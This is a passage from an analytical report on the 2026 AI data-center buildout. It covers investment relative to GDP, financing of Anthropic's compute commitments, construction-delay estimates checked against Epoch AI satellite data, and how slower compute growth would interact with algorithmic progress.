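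The 2 percent comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that compares $670 billion of planned company spending with the size of the US economy. Some of that money pays for data centers abroad. Epoch AI assumes about 70 percent of hyperscalers' investment is in the United States, which would reduce the figure to 1.4 percent. The close match with Epoch AI's total is partly coincidence, since the periods differ and spending rose quickly during the year.

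The 0.8 percent is the fairest figure to compare with American railroads, which averaged about 2.5 percent of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, but it is probably out of date. The four companies' spending rose by more than half between the first and third quarters. If AI investment in the United States kept pace, it had reached about 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter.

### What money buys quickly

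A deposit is the simplest way to shorten a wait. A developer that pays a turbine maker to reserve a production slot moves ahead of every buyer who orders later, but this doesn't increase the number of turbines the factory makes that year. Deposits add supply only if they lead the manufacturer to expand.

A prepayment can do more, because it moves the risk of a glut from the manufacturer to the customer. Suppose a parts factory costs $600 million and earns $150 million a year. If orders stop after three years, as turbine makers fear, the owner loses $150 million. If customers make a nonrefundable $150 million prepayment, the owner breaks even in the bad case and is much more likely to build. SK Hynix's five-year memory contracts, which usually require deposits, work partly this way, although a new fab still takes years to open.

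Large orders can also attract new suppliers. In December 2025 the data center developer Crusoe ordered 1.2 GW of gas turbines from Boom Supersonic, a startup that had been designing engines for a passenger jet. Boom planned its first deliveries for 2027.

Paying for grid upgrades or power plants can prevent delays over who bears the cost, but it does little to shorten construction. In Louisiana, Meta signed a long-term contract that supports three new gas plants, totaling about 2.3 GW, for its largest data center. State regulators approved the plants in August 2025, and the utility, Entergy, expected to open them in 2028 and 2029.

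Finding a site that already has power is faster. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites, with 1.43 GW of IT power, that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The sites' developers brought land, permits and access to power. Three of the developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, are bitcoin miners, whose business had already required large grid connections. Using several developers also let work proceed at all five sites at the same time.

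Renting chips that are already running is faster still. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power at the Colossus sites in Memphis, with a lower fee for the first two months (SpaceX filing, quoted in Willison 2026). Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic got within weeks what would have taken about two years to build, but the deal didn't add to the world's computing power, and it left SpaceX with less for its own models.

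This speed is expensive. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, of which $5.0 billion was for short-term commitments that cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The SpaceX deal would account for $3.75 billion of the short-term total if Anthropic classes it as short-term. The computing bill equaled 58 percent of the company's revenue, up from 48 percent in the previous quarter.

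Phillips-Robins and colleagues help explain why companies pay so much. In their financial model, a typical 100 MW US data center is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening it a year late costs about $550 million, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. For a 1 GW site, the same delay would cost about $5.5 billion, slightly more than the $5 billion price of the gas plant that might prevent it. The model relies on uncertain assumptions about future revenue, but its finding that a year's delay costs more than doubled electricity prices is consistent with what companies have done.

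### Workers and specialist factories

AI sites need many electricians, and many pipefitters to install liquid cooling and the fuel lines of gas plants. A contractor that offers high wages, overtime and lodging can staff one site within weeks, but mostly by taking workers from other sites. American apprenticeships in both trades usually last four or five years, so someone drawn in by those wages in 2026 would qualify around 2030, too late to relieve the shortage of 288,000 workers that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027.

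The existing training system has little spare capacity. The United States had about 800,000 electricians in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 80,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change jobs. Higher pay brought in workers faster for railway contractors, because most of their laborers needed little training. Data-center builders can still ease this constraint, because apprentices do useful work while they learn, and electrical rooms and cooling units can be assembled in factories, which reduces work on site.

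Suppliers have responded to strong demand at very different speeds. TSMC expanded advanced packaging quickly, but turbine makers are growing slowly despite much higher prices, and PJM's capacity auctions have attracted very little new supply. Where supply grows this slowly, higher prices mainly determine who gets what is available. AI companies can usually outbid utilities that serve households, so part of the delay falls on other customers.

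Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that chief financial officer Amy Hood told analysts demand still exceeded supply. The cut was only about 3 percent, so the construction delays moved some spending into the next year without seriously disrupting the plan.

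### Is finance itself a limit?

Until 2026, the largest technology companies could pay for data centers from the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had been growing by about 70 percent a year, and their operating cash flow by 23 percent. Using data through the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment would overtake cash flow around the third quarter.

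The results for that quarter partly confirm the projection. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital investment, so it turns negative when investment exceeds operating cash flow.

| Company | Projected crossover | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | – |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | –$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
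| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

Alphabet and Meta reached the crossover earlier than projected, although a European fine and a large purchase of inventory contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. Over a full year, the four companies other than Oracle still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Amazon was already well past the crossover, with a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over 12 months despite $168.3 billion of operating cash flow (Amazon, 2026).

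The companies pay for a server at once but spread its cost over about six years in their accounts, so all five are still profitable and can raise money from investors. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity, and Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

Anthropic is a harder test, because it is young and has far less cash. When it announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026 Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. About $15 billion was for the five Fluidstack sites. The other $34.5 billion was for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lenders provided it in several steps:

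1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips as they become available and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers most of what the lenders are still owed on $30 billion of the debt.

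Investors charged 5.75 percent on the largest portion, the $24 billion that has Broadcom's support. They charged 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without it, which is riskier partly because those lenders are also repaid last. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would have cost $660 million more a year, about as much as the electricity for a 1 GW site. Anthropic could probably have afforded that, but it is less clear that investors would have lent so much without Broadcom's support.

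Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI companies. The evidence supports this for 2026, but suppliers become more vulnerable when they back their customers' financing. In October Broadcom agreed to absorb losses on a second deal, a $63 billion chip lease. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would both lose a major customer and owe money to Anthropic's lenders.

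Anthropic had about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, against quarterly revenue of $17 billion, according to the latest accounts it published on November 2, 2026, ahead of its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on short-term computing, but it would have made a profit without about $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation program. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit.

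The total is less alarming than it looks because the commitments stretch to 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), an amendment eight days later raised the total slightly, with $70.7 billion due within a year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The amount due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. If computing continued to take 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times its rate in the third quarter. Three more quarters of growth at the latest rate of 47 percent would be enough, but growth had slowed from 144 percent the quarter before. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said the company plans for a scenario near the bottom tenth of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

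Some of the promised capacity may also fall through. Lü (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, a Chinese report on the filing, notes that about $214 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions, including whether Anthropic's partners can get financing. Those partners are often smaller companies with weaker credit than Amazon or Google. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three AI chip rental companies, described capital as the primary bottleneck. That is probably true for such companies, but the largest hyperscalers were still limited by supply.

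### What the US government has done

Construction times differ widely between countries where the same companies could invest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These estimates are rough and exclude early land permitting. Chips cost much the same everywhere, so grid connections and regulation, both of which governments influence, probably explain most of the gap.

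In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 MW and the power lines and plants that serve them. The order cannot speed up most of the approvals that delay projects, because states and counties issue them. Project Jupiter, for example, was still waiting for its state air permit 16 months later.

The same order directed agencies to offer federal land for data centers. The Department of Energy chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, aiming to have data centers running by the end of 2027. Federal land helps data centers less than land grants helped railways, because land is a tiny part of a data center's cost and a federal site still needs power. The big sites at Abilene, New Carlisle and Memphis are all on private land.

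Emergency orders have had a more immediate effect. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require a power plant to run for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025 the Energy Department used the law to stop two plants from closing, the 1.4 GW Campbell coal plant in Michigan and 0.8 GW of oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. It has since renewed those orders and added other plants. The orders preserve capacity that would take years to replace, but they can't add any, and old plants are costly to keep running. Campbell's owner put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September 2025, and customers across the region have to cover it.

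Public loans have mainly made projects cheaper. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion to restart the reactor at Three Mile Island whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy. Constellation had moved the expected restart from 2028 to 2027 before the loan, because the grid operator PJM had offered it an earlier connection.

The government has also helped the industry by exempting some of its imports from tariffs. According to Understanding AI, the exemption covers large computers, a category that includes most AI chips and has reached more than $200 billion a year in US imports. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent tariff on servers would cost a 100 MW data center $172 million over its life if buyers bore 60 percent of the tariff.

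| US measure | Effect so far |
|---|---|
| Faster federal reviews | Mainly an aim, since states control most permits |
| Federal land | An aim for the end of 2027 |
| Emergency orders | Kept more than 2 GW from closing, added none |
| Loan for Three Mile Island | Cheaper finance for a restart due in 2027 |
| FERC's orders on large loads | Proposals to shorten waits, still awaiting approval |
| Tariff exemption | Avoided a price increase |

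### China's power build

China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, about ten times as much as the United States. This exaggerates the difference in usable power, because about four-fifths of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. A better measure is electricity consumption, which rose in China by about 5 percent that year, or 500 terawatt-hours, an average of 57 GW. China's power system therefore met more new demand in one year than all the AI capacity that EPRI expects the United States to have in 2030.

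The contrast in transmission is just as large. China built a 12 GW line of about 3,300 kilometers from Xinjiang to Anhui in roughly three years. The developers of SunZia, a 3 GW line of about 900 kilometers from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and did not begin construction until 2023. Most of those 15 years went to permits, route changes and disputes, which more money would have done little to speed up.

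China's state-owned grid companies can borrow cheaply and build before customers sign contracts, and landowners have little power to stop them. China also makes its own transformers, so its utilities don't depend on imports. State Grid, the larger of the two main companies, plans to invest about 4 trillion yuan (roughly $570 billion) between 2026 and 2030. This approach wastes money when demand doesn't appear, and China's coal plants already stand idle about half the time. Chinese AI companies have gained less from it than one might expect, because they lack the advanced chips to use the power.

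## Are AI data centers being finished on time?

Many AI data centers are late. Estimates from the first half of 2026 suggested roughly 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due that year would miss their dates. But those estimates compare construction with developers' promises, which were for far more new capacity than developers opened in 2025. Satellite records of the largest AI sites show delays of several months, but also very fast growth over the same period.

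### Four estimates of delay

Sightline Climate, a research firm, tracked 777 projects larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since January 2024. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that 140 of these, with at least 16 GW of capacity worldwide, were due in 2026. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent to be late, partly because only 5 GW was under construction in February and large sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that of 110 projects due in 2025, 26 percent were late and another 10 percent had quietly changed their dates.

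The technology site TechSpot applied Sightline's worldwide figures to the United States and wrote that the projects would be "delayed or canceled", although Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributed the same 777 projects and the same range to a firm called Currence, so the article probably doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

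SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, estimated that about 40 percent of US data-center projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late. Its analysts look for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then check them against permits, company statements and interviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. At OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026, images from early April showed six cleared plots and construction on only one. OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule. Data that Epoch AI published in June support SynMax's assessment of this site. They show no working capacity there in April and project that the first part will be ready in about January 2027.

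SynMax's forecast in gigawatts is milder. *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, published in January, projected that 2026 would end at least 4 GW (18 percent) short of a 22.6 GW target. The two figures are compatible, because a project that slips from March to July is more than three months late but still opens in 2026.

Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) announced a white paper funded by Marex, a financial services company that trades commodities. The announcement doesn't define how late a project had to be to count as behind schedule, so its 35-50% range is hard to compare with other estimates. One of the paper's authors calls the inflated part of developers' plans "bragawatts". The paper's main concern is that prices for copper and transformers reflect what developers announce rather than what they build.

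Historically, about 72 percent of US data centers scheduled to open within the following four quarters have done so on time, according to *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank expected about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled over the next year to open on time, and about 50 percent of the capacity scheduled over the next two years. The forecast dates from May, although *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) described it as recent in late September.

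| Source | What it covers | What counts as late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 140 projects worldwide due in 2026 | Not open by the end of the year | 30–50% |
| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | More than three months late | About 40% |
| Oxford Smith School | Planned AI data centers | Behind schedule | 35–50% |
| Goldman Sachs | US capacity due within a year of May 2026 | Not open on time | About 40% |

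Even with these delays, more capacity could open in 2026 than in 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 opened that year, that would be 8 GW, a third more than in 2025. If 70 percent opened, it would be about 11 GW, nearly double the 2025 figure.

### The case against the headlines

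Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the most detailed criticism of these estimates in June. They trace the claim that half of US capacity for 2026 was delayed or canceled to an April 1 Bloomberg article, which used Sightline's figures of about 12 GW due in the United States and 5 GW under construction. Other outlets published stronger versions of the claim within days.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's sample leans toward speculative projects. Energy Abundance, for example, announced a 5 GW campus that would open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images showed no construction. APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus, with the first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a customer. An analyst who accepts such dates will record a delay when they pass, even though the project never had a realistic chance of meeting them. SemiAnalysis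 considers a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. It expects most projects with fewer than two in 2028 or later, if at all.

They also say that Sightline misses a lot of construction, since the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Arnold's *AI data center build advances at full speed* cites BloombergNEF's count of more than 23 GW under construction worldwide in September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States. The gap is partly because Sightline's 5 GW covers only projects due in 2026, while BloombergNEF's count includes sites that will open later, and the hyperscaler figure may too. But Sightline's coverage also looks incomplete, since it found nearly 6 GW opening worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs found 8.5 GW in the United States alone.

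SemiAnalysis's forecast hardly changed while the headlines spread. Over six months, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1 percent for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5 percent for those that other companies build and lease out. Most canceled projects had existed only as plans. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that experienced companies had reserved transformers and switchgear before construction began. Some also saved time by using prefabricated parts or Chinese suppliers. If a company canceled an order, the manufacturer could give its place in line to the next buyer.

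This is good evidence that the headlines were exaggerated, but weaker evidence that projects are on time. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and half the year remained when the article appeared. Both companies also stand to gain customers, SynMax when investors worry about hidden delays and SemiAnalysis when investors distrust free estimates.

SemiAnalysis also documents serious projects that were late. In March 2025 DataOne, which was building a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius, promised 100 MW by the end of the year. By mid-December only about 25 MW was running. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building. DataOne finished the first 50 MW in about 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, which was still very fast for the industry.

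Core Scientific, a data center developer, had a similar delay in Denton, Texas, partly because of bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's data show that the site had the equivalent of about 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 and 130,000 two months later, so much of the missing capacity arrived in early 2026. The delay at Project Jupiter is likely to be much longer.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Sightline and SynMax compare construction with developers' announced dates, while SemiAnalysis compares it with a forecast that already allowed for delays. Sightline and SemiAnalysis both find the worst delays among smaller and newer developers. A developer's announced date is therefore a poor forecast, especially if the developer has never built a large data center, but missed dates don't show that the industry is building less than informed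 analysts expected.

### Satellite records of the largest sites

Epoch AI's data are easier to check because it publishes them site by site. Its researchers identify chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and compare the result with permits and company statements. They date the start of construction to the first visible land clearing. They count a site as operational when there is evidence that it is drawing power, or by default 150 days after the roof is finished, provided cooling and power equipment is in place, according to Epoch AI's description of the method.

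In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the first gigawatt sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. It summarized this in its newsletter as build times that "can be 2 years or less" (Epoch AI, 2025). The estimates were partly forecasts, since none of the sites had reached 1 GW. They also exclude the time spent finding land, getting permits and arranging power, which can take longer than construction.

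The record for IT power at a single site has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. The ratio between these growth rates is about 1.4, which matches the 40 percent annual improvement in chips' efficiency.

The growth rate for compute is uncertain because it is estimated from only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates within their likely errors, most growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Even the low end is far above the growth rate of any mature railway or electric grid.

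### Checking the forecasts of November 2025

Epoch AI's early forecasts named five sites and the month in which each would probably reach 1 GW, so they can be tested directly. Those forecasts used facility power, while the ranking Epoch AI updated on November 6, 2026, uses IT power. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI by default multiplies it by about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for other companies. The table gives the results for every site by both measures.

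| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 (MW) | Facility power (MW) | Reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 | 1,244–1,452 | About March |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 | 1,135–1,324 | About July |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 | 763–890 | Not yet |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 | 811–946 | Not yet |
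| OpenAI, Abilene | July 2026 | 824 | 989–1,154 | Probably by November |

The dates in the last column are estimates based on each site's computing capacity. New Carlisle, for example, had 818,000 H100 equivalents in November 2026 and about 690,000 in late March. If power rose in proportion to computing capacity, it had about 875 MW of IT power in March, or 1,050 MW of facility power. It was therefore about two months late. Colossus 2 was about five months late and Abilene up to four.

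The result for Fairwater Atlanta is harder to interpret. Epoch AI listed the site in 2025 as Fayetteville, after the nearby town, and called it a borderline case. Its compute roughly doubled between October 2025 and November 2026, so Epoch AI may have overestimated its size rather than how fast Microsoft would build it. Prometheus looks more like a real delay. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have about 1 million H100 equivalents by October, but a later update lowered the figure to 770,000. Both sites could also have passed 1 GW even though estimates put them below it, because about one in five IT power estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

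The five sites did better as a group. The same update from Epoch AI raises its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW of IT power, which brings the five to about 5.3 GW of facility power, even with the lower conversion factor. The original forecast implied at least 5 GW by July, so the group reached that total no more than about five months late. If capacity doubles every ten months, a five-month delay leaves it 29 percent lower at any given date.

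Colossus 2 also met a different forecast, Epoch AI's prediction that it would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100 equivalents. The latest estimate is 1.475 million. A site can look on time or late depending on which milestone an analyst chooses.

Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site it tracks, in March 2026. That phase was running by mid-April, at most a few weeks late. The expected delay for the whole site is longer. Epoch AI had expected completion in September 2027 but now expects it in the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months later.

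The later completion date is probably a real delay, because the planned site does not seem to have grown. In 2025 Epoch AI put the site's cost at more than $100 billion. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $100 billion pays for about 2.3 GW, close to the 2,263 MW in the new ranking. Epoch AI may also have corrected a schedule that was too optimistic from the start.

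### How late are large projects usually?

*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5 percent of the more than 16,000 large projects in Flyvbjerg's records met both their budget and their schedule. By that standard, a sector in which about 72 percent of projects open on time looks very punctual.

The comparison makes data centers look more punctual than they are, though. Flyvbjerg's figure includes projects that finished on time but over budget. He also measures from the original decision to build, whereas Goldman Sachs looks at what was scheduled for the next four quarters. A developer may have postponed a project once or twice before it enters that schedule, and those delays aren't counted.

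The length of a delay is a better basis for comparison. A 2014 study of 245 large dams by Atif Ansar (also the lead author of the Oxford white paper), Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that eight in ten were late and that construction took on average 44 percent longer than planned. If Colossus 2 reached 1 GW in July 2026, it took about 17 months instead of the planned 12, or roughly 40 percent longer. Fairwater Wisconsin had 22 months to go when Epoch AI made its forecast. It now looks likely to take 29 to 31 months from that date, or 32 to 41 percent longer. The percentage would be smaller if measured from the start of construction.

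Two sites are too few to establish an average, but overruns of this size are ordinary for large construction. Measured in months, the delays are much shorter than for most infrastructure because the original schedules are short. A 40% overrun on a one-year schedule is about five months, while the dams were late by more than two years on average.

Flyvbjerg also finds that projects made of many repeated parts tend to go better than those built as one large, unique structure. In his data, the average cost overrun is 1 percent for solar farms and 120 percent for nuclear plants. Data centers are closer to solar farms because a campus consists of similar halls. The owner can start using one hall while workers build the next, so a late campus usually has some capacity running. The main exceptions are delays to shared parts, such as a substation or a gas pipeline, which can hold up every hall at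 once, as at Project Jupiter.

### Has the curve shifted or bent?

Growth has slowed only if capacity's annual percentage increase has fallen. Goldman Sachs's figures, which cover US data centers of all kinds, allow a rough test. It expected additions of 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027 to bring the total to about 95 GW, which implies about 45 GW at the end of 2025.

| Year | Capacity added (GW) | Total at year end (GW) | Growth |
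|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.4 | 37 | 21% |
| 2025 | 8.5 | 45 | 23% |
| 2026, Goldman Sachs's forecast | 13.6 | 59 | 30% |
| 2026, at the first quarter's pace | 8.8 | 54 | 20% |

Goldman Sachs's 13.6 GW figure seems to allow for delays already, although the bank calls it "scheduled". Its delay-adjusted forecast for the last three quarters is 11.5 GW, and adding the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter gives almost the same total. If the 11.5 GW is 60 percent of what developers planned for those quarters, the full schedule for the year was about 21 GW, close to SynMax's 22.6 GW.

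Growth therefore did not slow in 2025. To match that year's 23 percent growth, the United States needed to add about 10.5 GW in 2026, or 2.8 GW in each of the last three quarters. No full count for 2026 was available in early December, but evidence from the second half of the year mostly points to continued growth. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged delays but found that companies were still starting many new projects. Supplier delays reduced Microsoft's planned investment by only about 3 percent.

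Weak demand doesn't seem to be holding construction back either. In the main US markets, only 1.4 percent of data center capacity was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

AI sites have grown much faster than data centers as a whole. The largest had about 470,000 H100 equivalents in late December 2025 and 1.475 million in the latest data, about 11 months later. That is 3.1 times as many, close to the 3.0 times implied by the trend of doubling every seven months. The largest site's capacity stayed on trend in a year when all five leading sites missed their dates for reaching 1 GW. This is possible because the trend reflects what companies built in earlier years, when they were also late.

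The evidence through 2026 therefore suggests that data-center capacity is arriving several months late rather than growing more slowly. Construction times do not appear to have been lengthening before 2026 either. SynMax found that the median time from the first visible structure to opening fell by five months in 2025.

Finishing on time will be harder in 2027. In August 2026 the research firm IIR Energy expected about 37 GW of US data centers to open in 2027, but developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of that. The median project takes 18 months from land clearing to completion, so one that started in August 2026 would typically open in February 2028. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, SynMax expected only 20 GW or slightly more to be completed in 2027.

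Even adding 22 GW in 2027 would not be a slowdown, because capacity would still grow by 37 percent if it had reached 59 GW at the end of 2026. But if companies could add only 22 GW again in 2028, growth would slow to 27 percent.

The size of the largest data center will be a less informative measure until the second half of 2027, because Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 before then. It projects about 3.5 million H100 equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana in January 2028. A year without a new record would be consistent with those construction schedules. But if both sites were delayed until well into 2028 and no other site replaced them, the growth of the largest data centers would have slowed.

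## If computing power grew more slowly, would AI progress slow too?

The largest AI data centers kept growing at their usual pace through 2026, but shortages of turbines or memory could slow their growth by the early 2030s. AI would then probably improve more slowly too. In a simple calculation, a severe slowdown in the growth of computing power reduces the rate of progress by between a quarter and two-thirds. The size of the reduction depends mostly on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without ever more computing power for experiments.

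### More chips, better chips and better algorithms

Developers can get more compute by buying more chips or better ones. Capacity at the largest single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, but that is only a rough guide to total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Chips do about 40 percent more calculation per watt each year and, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), about 30 percent more per dollar.

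Compute would grow even if construction slowed sharply, because chips keep improving. If AI's power supply grew by only 6 percent a year, as the American rail network did between 1870 and 1890, compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year (1.06 × 1.4 ≈ 1.5), provided companies kept replacing old chips with ones that did 40 percent more per watt each year.

Developers can also find better algorithms, which here include model design, training methods and data selection. Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as needing less compute to reach the same capability. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute, or a better model with the same amount. Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed, so doubling both is equivalent to quadrupling compute. Researchers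 call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

### How fast are algorithms improving?

The estimate of a sixfold gain each year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To separate algorithms from compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same training recipe with different amounts of compute. They fitted the formula

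*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. On average *k* was 0.168, and among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Two of the Llama families imply gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, while the third, Llama 3.1, implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, their central estimate would have been between fourfold and fivefold a year.

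Other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the gain at about 3.5-fold a year, and a 2024 study that Ho also led puts it at about threefold. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the lowest figure. Patel and Han trained small models using each year's public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

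| Estimate | Gain in efficiency a year | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (range 1–50) | Leading models on 38 tests |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | Length of tasks that models can complete |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | Earlier language models |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | Small models, public methods and data |

Patel and Han's figure is probably too low for leading developers. Their largest training runs used 10^19 calculations, one ten-millionth as many as a run of 10^26, and some improvements help much more at large scale. They also left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

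### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies usually keep training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how much of AI progress came from algorithms. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

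The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even so, the disclosure weakens forecasts of power demand that assume training runs must grow fourfold every year.

Some of Anthropic's data show capability rising without any improvement in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. It also uses compute, so better algorithms may not account for all of the gain.

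A run of 10^26 operations is now small compared with the computing power Anthropic can use. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days. Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, with 818,000 H100 equivalents, could finish it in three and a half days.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in a single quarter. Besides serving customers, the company needs compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (model-generated training material). Kaplan therefore calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, while also arguing that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

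### What a slowdown would cost if algorithms kept improving

Suppose compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold. Effective compute then grows about 20-fold. In Ho and colleagues' formula, each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability, so the right way to compare growth rates is by their logarithms:

ln 3.3 + ln 6 = 1.194 + 1.792 = 2.986

If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold and algorithms keep improving as before, the sum becomes

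ln 1.5 + ln 6 = 0.405 + 1.792 = 2.197,

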